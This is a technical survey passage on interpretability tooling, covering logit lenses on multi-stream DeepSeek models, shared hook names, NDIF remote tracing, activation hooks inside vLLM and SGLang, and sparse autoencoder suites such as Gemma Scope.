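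The final merging step is closest to the original logit lens. As Raschka explains, V4 merges its streams with a separate learned step before the final normalization and the unembedding. Applying that step at every layer gives the model's actual output at the last layer. But the step was trained only on the last layer's streams, so it may give little weight to streams that matter in earlier layers. The weights that the next part of the model uses to read the streams avoid this problem, but they may not produce the model's output at the last layer.

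The choice is likely to matter because V4-Flash's streams point in different directions. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between them after the first layer, where 1 means the same direction. A lens that always follows stream 0 would track a stream that the model reads heavily at first and much less later. If the lens's predictions got worse halfway through the layers, the cause might just be that the model reads stream 0 less there.

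In DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the first two options are the same. Each part computes the read weights for the next one, and the model merges the final streams with the weights from the last part. A lens that uses the weights computed this way at every layer therefore shows what the next part receives and matches the model's output at the end.

*Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applied a lens to each stream separately in models that gained extra streams during finetuning. It also removed one stream at a time to measure how the model's preference for the correct answer changed. The most important stream varied by prompt, and there was little evidence that any one stream dominated. The per-stream lens is therefore useful for showing what each stream contains, but finding out which stream the model relies on requires an intervention.

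V4.1 also has a component that is part of neither attention nor the experts. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, layers 1 and 14 look up sequences of two to four tokens in a large table and write the result into the residual stream. This gives a token's stream another way, besides attention, to receive information about earlier tokens. Someone who looked only at attention patterns could miss this route, and an attribution that added up only the attention and expert outputs would omit the table's contribution to the stream.

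### Arguments for and against uniform names

Lin argues that standard hook points let researchers compare models "apples-to-apples" without writing special cases for each one. Dumas makes a similar case for nnterp. Without shared names, researchers must either accept one tool's limits or maintain separate code for each architecture, and either choice makes a result harder to replicate on another model.

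Researchers can also use shared names to find real differences between architectures. *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* compares the attention heads of multi-stream models with those of an ordinary model. Induction heads were similar in both, but heads that attended to the previous token in the ordinary model were attention sinks in the multi-stream models, putting most of their weight on a token that carries little information. The comparison works because adding streams doesn't change the definition of an attention pattern. The author was still checking whether some of the other findings about heads were noise.

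The argument against shared names is that they can hide the differences a study should be looking for. Dumas acknowledges that the inconsistent names in Hugging Face's library partly reflect real differences between architectures. A researcher who compares `ln1` in Llama and OLMo 2, or counts important key heads in GPT-2 and Llama, gets numbers that look comparable but aren't. More broadly, Peng and colleagues point out that most methods assume a single residual stream, so they don't transfer directly to models with several.

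TransformerLens has moved partway towards this second view. It describes its old hook names as uniform across architectures and the bridge's new ones as "architecture-native". In practice, the new names are still largely uniform, and `ln1` is one example.

The case for sharing names selectively is stronger, because a misleading name can go unnoticed, while a missing one stops the program. Shared names are fairly safe for quantities defined the same way in every model, such as the logits, or the stream entering a layer in models with only one stream. The meanings of names such as `ln1`, "key" and "neuron" depend more on the model's design, so a study that compares them across families should give each model's equation along with the hook name.

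Some tools don't apply a shared name where it fits an architecture poorly. The bridge leaves out query, key and value hooks for OpenELM, and its effective attention function stops with an error on the first version of Mamba. candle-mi, a library that keeps TransformerLens' names for transformers, has separate operations for removing or steering the state of RWKV, a recurrent model. A script written for attention heads won't run on that state by accident, so the researcher has to decide what the equivalent experiment is.

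## Running analyses on shared remote models: NDIF

Every trace needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, which exceeds the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte H100 processors, so few research groups can run it themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open-weight models on shared hardware and runs researchers' nnsight code on them for free.

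A team at Northeastern University led by computer scientist David Bau develops the service. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in 2024 with a $9 million grant, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The service runs on processors in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one node with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six nodes with four A40s each.

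Users sign up for a free key. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the models as open for public use, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded hardware is only for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can install the software on their own machines.

### One request from start to finish

This trace, adapted from NDIF's examples, applies the logit lens to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

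```python
model = nnsight.TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")

with model.trace(text, remote=True):
    h_l  = model.model.layers[40].output
    lens = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h_l))
    word = lens[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
```

In the first line, nnsight builds an empty version of the model from its configuration, without downloading the weights. This version has the right module names and array shapes, which is enough for writing a trace.

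With `remote=True`, nnsight packages the block with the prompt and sends it to NDIF. *NNsight and NDIF* describes an earlier version in which the package was an intervention graph in JSON, a common text format for data. The current server instead receives the user's code and runs it. The server queues the request, then passes it to the processors that hold the model.

A model of this size doesn't fit on one processor, so NDIF splits the weights across several. An activation may then be split across them too. According to the paper, NDIF gathers the pieces into a full array before the user's code uses it, and splits the result again afterwards. The user can therefore write the trace as if the model ran on a single processor.

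When the run ends, the server puts the saved values in a file store and nnsight downloads them. In this example, the only saved value is a single token number, so the activations and logits stay on the server.

The waiting time depends heavily on what the user chooses to save. Suppose a researcher wants the lens's top prediction at all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 tokens of text. The model's residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so downloading the activations and applying the lens locally would require transferring 131 gigabytes, which takes 36 minutes at 60 megabytes per second. Applying the lens on the server and saving only the predicted tokens would reduce the transfer to 64 megabytes, which takes about a second.

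Some analyses, such as training a probe, need many runs. For these, nnsight can group several traces into a session and send it as one request. Later traces can use values from earlier ones without the user having to download and re-upload them. The paper's example uses a session to train a small addition to an MLP. The server creates the new weights and updates them over many batches, and the user retrieves them at the end.

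### The same code on a small and a large model

To test the lens locally first, the researcher changes the model's name to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, loads its weights with `dispatch=True` and deletes `remote=True`. The only change inside the trace is the layer number, because the small model has 32 layers and the large one has 80. NDIF recommends developing a method on a small model before running it on a large one.

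Without a service like NDIF, moving an experiment to a much larger model usually means rewriting it to work with code that splits the model across processors. Anyone replicating the result then has to rebuild the same setup, whereas with NDIF they need only the trace and an account. In July 2025, NDIF (2025) released a notebook that takes readers through the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues.

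Hard-coded numbers can still tie a script to one model. The paper's sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B sets the probe's width to 4,096, which is right for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 405B model's stream has 16,384 entries, so the code would stop with an error. Reading the width from the model's configuration avoids this.

NDIF also doesn't standardize module names, so moving a trace from Llama to another model family requires the same renaming as it would when running the models locally.

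### Sharing one copy of a model

Everyone who uses a hosted model shares one copy of its weights. In the version the paper describes, requests run one at a time, each in its own forward pass. An intervention changes activations only during its own run, so the next user gets the original model. A user whose code needs the weights gets a copy of them. The developers planned to batch several users' prompts together later, with each user's code restricted to that user's rows of the batch.

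Anthropic's Garcon needed a separate copy of the model for each researcher because it let them run any code on the server, which the paper considers unsafe when several people use the same model. An intervention graph is easier to control because it contains only operations that nnsight has recorded. NDIF lost some of that protection when nnsight replaced graphs with ordinary Python code.

The server now needs other ways to limit what the code can do. NNsight's documentation includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs. The server software can also start a new process for each untrusted request, which keeps the user's code apart from the process that holds the model. However, NDIF's server documentation describes this as "process separation, not a security boundary". It helps against accidents such as a crashing script, but a determined attacker might get past it.

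By default, a server without a login system treats requests as trusted and runs their code in the same process as the model. This suits a researcher who is the only user. According to the documentation, operators should turn on authentication before anyone else can reach the server.

NDIF leaves it to each model's maker to decide who can use the model. Before sending a request, nnsight has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face, where some makers, including Meta, require users to accept their terms first.

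### Speed compared with a university cluster

*NNsight and NDIF* also compares the service with running nnsight on a cluster, using the same machine and the same 32-sentence patching task as in its comparison of libraries. The models were Llama 3.1 and OPT, an older family of open models from Meta. On the cluster, setup meant loading the weights, while NDIF already had them in memory. The average times in seconds were:

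| Model | Setup, cluster | Setup, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| OPT 30B | 11.34 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

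The paper reports that NDIF improves runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but this holds only if runtime includes setup. With setup included, NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters. Patching alone was slower on NDIF for every model, mostly because of the time spent communicating with the server.

The cluster loads the model only once, so it gains on NDIF as an experiment gets longer. At these speeds, it would overtake NDIF on the ninth batch of sentences with Llama 3.1 8B and on about the 114th with the 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers who already have a suitable node would therefore do better to use it for long experiments. NDIF's speed matters less to everyone else, because they couldn't run the larger models without it.

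Waiting for other users can take longer than the run itself. The NDIF team simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once, each requesting one layer's output on a short prompt. As the number of users grew, the median response time rose roughly in proportion, and response times became less predictable. These requests were very small, and a long training session would presumably hold up the queue for much longer.

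### Petals and the cost of moving activations

Unlike NDIF, which came two years later, *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) runs a model on volunteers' machines, each hosting some of the layers. Activations travel over the internet from one machine to the next. To intervene, a researcher receives the residual stream at some layer, changes it on their own computer and sends it back. This solves the security problem because nobody has to run a stranger's code, but every intervention moves activations across the network twice.

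The NDIF team set up private versions of both systems on a server with one A6000 GPU and a network speed of about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems ran at similar speeds when they only ran the model and returned its final activations. For activation patching, NDIF was much faster because it patched the activations and computed the difference between the two answers' logits on the server, then returned only that difference.

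A rough calculation shows why the gap can be large. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, one layer's activations take 5.2 megabytes in 16-bit precision. Sending them to the researcher and back takes about 0.17 seconds at the speed in the test. Patching every token at every layer of a 32-layer model requires 640 interventions, so the transfers alone would add almost two minutes.

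The test used a single server, so it left out the delays between volunteers' machines that a real Petals network would have. It also left out NDIF's queue.

### The models on offer

In June 2026 NDIF's home page labelled the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 "warm". Hot models are presumably already loaded on the processors, while warm ones have to be loaded first. NDIF can't keep all four models loaded at once because its node of eight H200s has only about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 even in 8-bit precision.

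Both hot models are Llama models, so researchers can use them to check whether a result holds at another size, but not in another family. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek R1 that NDIF added in February 2025 don't help much with testing another family, since they are Llama models that DeepSeek trained further. The full DeepSeek R1 is a better test because it has latent attention and a mixture of experts.

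In September 2025, NDIF announced that users would be able to deploy any model from Hugging Face, and it invited researchers to pilot this. Its home page now offers deployment on demand. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* extends this to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Its examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Deployment still requires free memory, and users have to wait for the model to load.

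People who don't write code can explore hosted models through Workbench, a website that NDIF opened for public testing in October 2025. According to NDIF's home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or nnsight. Fewer probably relied on the remote service, because nnsight also runs locally.

NDIF can host only open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* gives GPT-4 and Claude as examples of models NDIF can't host, and encourages their developers to offer similar access themselves.

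### A European pilot

A test of a second service better shows what can go wrong in daily use. For *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) set up NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and gave 16 researchers from seven European countries access for about six weeks. The server had eight A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Most requests succeeded, including on the busiest day, when there were more than 700. But models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several processors. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Users asked for automatic retries, compressed results and a way to train SAEs on the server, which would avoid many of the downloads.

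Memory was the main constraint. Models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 Small, which needs about half a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48-gigabyte GPU. A Llama-based DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters took two more, and one with 70 billion took the other five. Users also wanted Qwen and Gemma 3, and to be able to switch models during a session. Both requests matter for portability, because researchers can check a result on a second model family only if the server has room for it.

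About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, and another third estimated 30–50%. These figures are weak evidence because, as Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge, few participants responded. The reported percentages are consistent with only six replies.

The team also tried the software on another university's cluster, which had AMD processors instead of Nvidia ones. Most of the model code worked with small changes, but the cluster's rules caused more trouble. The cluster didn't allow Docker, the packaging system that NDIF uses, and it gave each job a fixed time limit, but a shared service has to run continuously. A university with plenty of processors may therefore be unable to offer its own NDIF without changing how it runs its cluster.

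### Matching software versions

A remote trace depends on the software on both the user's machine and the server. If the user's machine has a version of the transformers library older than 4.54 and the server has a newer one, the change in Llama's layer output format can make the remote result wrong even though the local test passed. NNsight includes a tool that compares the Python and package versions on the two machines and highlights differences in the most important packages.

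Researchers can't keep the shared service on an old version, so a trace that worked when a paper came out may need changes later. They can get around this by running their own server. NDIF publishes its software as a ready-made image with the packages already installed, and nnsight needs only the new server's address:

```python
nnsight.CONFIG.API.HOST = "http://localhost:8001"
```

The trace stays the same, but the researcher then has to provide the hardware.

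## Reading activations inside fast inference engines

Even researchers who have the hardware for a very large model may find it too slow to study. The interpretability company Goodfire needed activations for 3 billion tokens to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken almost a year. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company did this overnight by collecting the activations inside an inference engine.

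### Why Hugging Face models are slow at this scale

Most research tools run Hugging Face's version of a model in eager mode, in which the CPU starts each GPU operation separately. Small operations often finish before the CPU has started the next one, which leaves the GPU idle. The code also processes texts in fixed batches, and a batch ends only when its longest answer is finished. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters need many GPUs, and the simplest setup puts a different block of layers on each, so only one GPU works at a time.

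How much this matters depends on the task. In the prefill phase, the model processes many prompt tokens at once, which keeps the GPU busy with large matrix multiplications. In the decode phase, it generates an answer one token at a time, so the delays between operations take up more of the total time. A researcher who only wants to read activations can often skip decode. A token's activations depend on the text up to that point, regardless of who wrote it, so the researcher can save the model's answers and run them through prefill later. Steering an answer while the model writes it requires decode.

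Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang speed up both phases by filling each pass with tokens from many requests, splitting layers across GPUs that work in parallel, and fusing neighbouring operations into one. As a result, a hook written for a Hugging Face model may receive different data or never run.

### What a hook receives in vLLM

Suppose one pass contains a five-token prompt from user A, a three-token prompt from user B and the latest token of an answer to user C. Hugging Face code would keep the three texts apart in a three-dimensional array, but vLLM puts all nine tokens into one two-dimensional array. If the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, the array is 9 × 4,096. The line `h += v` would then steer all three users' requests, and `h[:, -1]` would select the last stream entry of every token instead of the last token of each text, as it did on Llama after transformers 4.54.

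Engines also cut long prompts into chunks. If a chunk holds 2,000 tokens, a 10,000-token prompt takes five passes. A hook that saves the last token's activation on every pass would save four activations from the middle of the prompt along with the one the researcher wanted.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the output. The GPUs then add their parts together in a step called an all-reduce. If two GPUs compute (1, 0) and (1, 2), both hold (2, 2) after the all-reduce, but a hook placed just before that step would read only (1, 0) on the first GPU. Some setups also split the tokens. AWS documents a version of vLLM for its own chips in which each of eight devices holds an eighth of the tokens during prefill.

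The largest models may also need pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different machines. vLLM gives DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B as examples. The hook then has to run on whichever machine holds the layer.

Because of fusion, a layer's output may not be the full residual stream. As vLLM's *fused allreduce rms norm* documents, one operation can do the all-reduce, add the result to the stream and normalize the sum:

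r′ = r + (o_1 + … + o_n)

next input = RMSNorm(r′)

Here r is the stream so far and o_1 to o_n are the partial outputs from n GPUs. Since the addition now happens together with the next normalization, a layer can end before its MLP output has joined the stream. vLLM's Llama layers, for instance, return the MLP output and the rest of the stream separately:

```python
mlp_out, resid = layer_output
h_l = mlp_out + resid               # the full residual stream
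```

If `resid` is (3, 1) and `mlp_out` is (2, 0), the full stream is their sum, (5, 1). A script that takes the first item, as older Hugging Face scripts did, gets (2, 0). This has the right shape, so the logit lens would still return a prediction, but it would be based on the output of a single MLP.

Steering can also go wrong if it is applied to the MLP output before that output has been summed across GPUs. Adding a vector v on each of eight GPUs then changes the residual stream by 8v. Adding v to `resid` on every GPU is correct, because each GPU has a full copy. A test on one GPU wouldn't reveal the difference.

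Engines also record the GPU operations of a forward pass in advance, as a CUDA graph, and replay them without the CPU. An ordinary hook is a Python function that runs on the CPU, so the replay skips it. A tool must either turn off CUDA graphs, which slows inference, or build its own operations into the graph.

Even a hook that only reads activations can slightly change the model's output. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen3 model in vLLM. Most hook points left the output bit-for-bit identical, but reading queries or keys in 16-bit precision changed it because the hook interrupted a fused operation and forced extra rounding.

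### vLLM-Lens from request to result

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, released vLLM-Lens to handle this bookkeeping. It is a vLLM plugin for reading and steering the residual stream. This example, adapted from Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, uses the institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, to read one layer:

```python
config = GenerateConfig(
    max_tokens=1,
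    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [21]}})

output = await model.generate(messages, config=config)
h_l = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

The plugin intercepts the call and takes out the extra arguments. If the hooks don't exist yet, it adds them to vLLM's worker processes (usually one per GPU). It also sends the workers any steering vectors.

During each pass, the plugin uses vLLM's lists of request names and token start positions to find the request's tokens. For the nine-token batch above, the positions are 0, 5, 8 and 9, so user B's tokens are in rows 5 to 7. The plugin reads or steers only those rows.

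The plugin reads from one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, because all of them hold the same residual stream after the all-reduce. It has to steer on every GPU to keep these copies identical. It moves the saved activations to CPU memory and compresses them without loss.

When the answer is complete, the plugin collects the activations from the workers and attaches them to the response. vLLM often computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer, so the plugin trims the extra activations.

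Within a single batch, a researcher can run a probe on one conversation, steer another and chat with the model in a third. Previously, researchers commonly generated the conversations in vLLM and then loaded the model again in Hugging Face for the white-box analysis.

The logit lens carries over easily because it needs only h_l from the engine. For Llama 3.1 70B, the unembedding takes up about 2.1 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, so the last step can run on a much smaller machine. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) used a similar approach with another engine, DeepSpeed, saving the activations while the model generated text and applying the unembedding afterwards. On Llama 3.1 8B, this was 33 to 42 times faster than the paper's multi-GPU version of Wang's LogitLens4LLMs, which ran the model again for each layer. Llama 3.1 70B generated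 about 21 tokens per second on four 48-gigabyte GPUs.

Activation patching should also be possible on the residual stream, although vLLM-Lens has no separate command for it. The researcher reads the stream at the same token in the original and corrupted runs, then adds the difference to the corrupted run as a steering vector:

h_corrupted + (h_original − h_corrupted) = h_original

Patching a single attention head would require a new hook. Cooney writes that users have to edit the source code to add one, and suggests nnsight or TransformerLens for more flexibility.

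### The vLLM-Lens benchmarks

The institute's developers timed how long several tools took to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B and save the residual stream at one layer for every token. They used default settings. For tools without automatic batching, they started with batches of 512 and halved the size until the job fit in memory.

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
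|---|---|
| vLLM, without saving activations | About 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face with hooks | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

nnsight was slower on vLLM than Hugging Face was with ordinary hooks, so running on a fast engine doesn't guarantee speed. The developers thought most of nnsight's gap came from problems that its team was already fixing. In a provisional test, the coming version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though it was still 1.9 times slower on four. The figure of 10.6 is therefore probably out of date for NDIF's current version, 0.8.4, which still supports vLLM.

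The developers also warn that they had optimized vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster, which may have favoured it. But they expect its advantage to be larger in real audits, where different requests need different operations. The benchmark covers one old model and one layer, so the ratios may not hold for other analyses.

A second benchmark ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

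| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5, in 8-bit precision | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

A researcher with 16 H100s can therefore test probes on a trillion-parameter model in under five minutes. The table doesn't show how much faster vLLM-Lens is than other tools at this scale. The developers tried nnsight's vLLM backend on several machines, but it ran out of memory.

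### Independent tests and newer tools

Two university teams have since measured how much hooks slow inference, though both were also presenting their own tools and neither tested vLLM-Lens. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which raised the average time between generated tokens by 154% with nnsight, 443% with TransformerLens and 1.2% with their own system. Across their steering and probing tests, nnsight and TransformerLens reduced tokens processed per second by at least 85%, so a job takes at least 6.7 times as long.

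Yu and colleagues measured how much tools slowed down Hugging Face models with seven hooks in every layer. nnsight added 54–71% to the running time, and plain PyTorch hooks added 34–60%. Their own library, DMI-Lib, added 0.4–6.8%.

OrigaMI and DMI-Lib are fast because they build their operations into the CUDA graph. vLLM Hook, an IBM plugin, now does the same. Yu and colleagues found its first version unusable in their setting because it took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token, even at one request per second. Ko, Fang and colleagues released the new version in November, and it keeps the graphs by default. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining overhead as small.

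Some of these tools also recover attention weights, which fast attention kernels never store. vLLM Hook saves the queries and keys of chosen heads and recomputes the weights from them afterwards. OrigaMI modifies the kernel to export only weights above a threshold. Each token's weights sum to 1, so a threshold of 0.01 keeps at most 100 weights per token in each head, however long the prompt is. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, exporting these weights increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. The exported weights are probably enough for an induction test, but an analysis that depends on many weak weights would need the ones OrigaMI leaves out.

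Reading everything at once is still slow because the connection between the GPU and the CPU limits how much data can be moved. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 hooks in a prefill test, including full attention patterns, DMI-Lib took about seven to eight times as long as normal. Dropping the activations of some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. Researchers can do this if a sample of texts is enough, but not if they need every token.

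Engines also save time by reusing the stored keys and values of prompts that begin the same way. If one prompt has been steered, another could reuse its changed values. A hook would receive no activations for the reused tokens. OrigaMI can't yet apply different analyses to requests that share a stored beginning.

### Standard hook points in interp-engine

interp-engine, Lin's library with 34 standard hook points, runs on vLLM by default. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, uses it for steering, circuit tracing and other tools.

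Lin reports that interp-engine had over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but was only about seven times faster in a demonstration of the Jacobian Lens, one of the site's tools. The difference probably arises because throughput counts many requests running together. Someone studying a single prompt should expect a speedup closer to seven times.

Lin's team also compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face and other interpretability tools. The team found several errors in the other tools this way and helped fix them. The test scripts are public, so anyone can rerun them.

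### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire modified SGLang because it judged this would take fewer changes than modifying vLLM. It read activations from only one layer, after the MLP output had been added to the residual stream, where every GPU already held the complete vector. It ran only prefill, on texts prepared in advance, so it could do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode.

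The modified engine copies each activation to a reserved part of GPU memory so the model can continue immediately. A background process moves the copies to CPU memory. A second process separates the mixed batches into individual texts, works out each token's position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

On a machine with eight GPUs, the pipeline handled 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines could process all 3 billion tokens in six hours, whereas Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take almost a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Saving all 61 layers would take roughly 2,000 terabytes, so researchers have to choose a layer before the run.

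Goodfire used the activations to train an SAE, then steered the model with the SAE's latents while it reasoned through coding tasks. The steering code built on the same changes to SGLang. The speed of 14,000 tokens per second applies only to reading prepared text, not to steering.

### Which analyses remain possible

| Tool | Where it reads or intervenes | Analyses it suits |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Logit lens, probes, steering, patching a token's whole stream |
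| vLLM Hook v1 | Layer outputs, and queries and keys for reading only | Probes, steering, attention weights of chosen heads |
| OrigaMI | Inputs and outputs of attention and MLPs, values inside attention, expert choice | Probes, SAEs, steering that depends on an earlier layer |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points | Comparing components across model families, steering |
| nnsight on vLLM | Modules in vLLM's version of the model | Custom traces |
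| Goodfire's version of SGLang | Residual stream | Collecting data for SAEs, steering |
| Hugging Face with nnsight or TransformerLens | Almost any activation, including gradients | Full attention patterns, gradient-based attribution, training interventions |

Blum and colleagues' survey of 20 methods gives a rough idea of how much a tool loses by offering only the residual stream. They classify 12 as acting only after the MLP, where the residual stream is usually enough. Four others require attention scores, two change which experts run, and two intervene in or after attention. The survey covers methods for monitoring and controlling a model in use, so it probably understates how often circuit research needs individual heads and neurons.

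vLLM doesn't compute gradients, so methods that rely on them still need a slower tool. Moving a trace from Hugging Face to vLLM can also require changes even when the model stays the same. vLLM has its own code for each architecture and, in Llama, computes queries, keys and values with one combined matrix. A trace that reads `q_proj` won't find it there.

Engine updates create further work. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a complete rewrite of the code that prepares and runs each pass. The public interface stayed the same, but plugins attach to the internal code, and the new vLLM Hook requires the rewritten version. When the institute ran its benchmarks, nnsight supported only one release of vLLM. A researcher may therefore have to wait for a plugin update before studying a new model that needs a newer version of the engine.

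## What a released sparse autoencoder suite contains

Most researchers can't train SAEs on Goodfire's scale, but they can download trained SAEs for several smaller models. A suite is a set of these SAEs, usually covering many layers of one or more models. One of the largest is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

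An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x, but nearly all of its entries are zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so x̂ is the constant b_dec plus a few of these directions, each weighted by its latent's strength. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize. One latent in Gemma Scope 2, for instance, responds to text about online scams.

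The function σ decides which latents are active. Both Gemma Scope suites use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ_i:

JumpReLU(z_i) = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to minimize this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents, known as L0, multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one.

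Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and all biases are zero, the latents' strengths before thresholding are 4, 3 and 4.8. The result then depends on the thresholds:

| Thresholds | f | x̂ | Squared error | L0 | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | (0, 0, 4.8) | (2.88, 3.84) | 1.96 | 1 | 2.96 | 4.96 |
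| 2, 2, 5 | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

When λ rises from 1 to 3, the reconstruction with the lower loss changes from the exact one with two latents to the rougher one with a single latent.

Ordinary gradients can't train the thresholds, because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect, and when it does, it abruptly switches a latent on or off. Gemma Scope therefore uses an approximate gradient, which depends on the latents whose strengths are close to their thresholds.

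TopK SAEs, the main alternative, keep the K strongest latents at every token. With K at 50, the SAE uses as many latents for a comma as for a rare technical term, while a JumpReLU SAE can vary the number from token to token.

### Transcoders and models that span layers

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It reads the normalized input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

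ŷ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

A transcoder's training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping f sparse. An SAE trained on the MLP's output shows what the MLP wrote to the residual stream. A transcoder also shows which parts of the input led to that output, which makes it useful for tracing circuits. If a researcher holds the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another in a later layer is the first latent's strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the second latent's encoder weights. For example, a strength of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 add 2 to the later latent's value before its threshold.

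A skip transcoder adds a learned matrix from the input straight to the output:

ŷ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec + W_skip · x

MLPs behave partly like a plain matrix multiplication. The skip connection takes over that part, which leaves the latents free for the rest.

A crosscoder represents activations from several layers with a single set of latents. Separate SAEs might represent one concept with a different latent in each layer, and a crosscoder can combine those latents into one. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders are "weakly causal", which means each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

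A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The number of layer pairs to connect grows quickly with depth, from 351 in the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B to 1,953 in the 62-layer 27B model. Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### Gemma Scope for Gemma 2

Most earlier work on SAEs for larger models covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the best-known SAEs were trained on closed models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The full set has more than 2,000 SAEs, including versions with different sparsity levels.

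Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs at three sites: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. The MLP SAEs take the output after Gemma 2's extra normalization, so hooking the MLP module itself gives them the wrong activation. The attention SAEs take the heads' concatenated outputs, before the matrix W_O combines them.

Lieberum and colleagues also released SAEs of several widths (numbers of latents) for the same layer. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but a latent in a narrow SAE often splits into several more specialized ones in a wide SAE. They leave open whether this makes wide SAEs more or less useful in practice.

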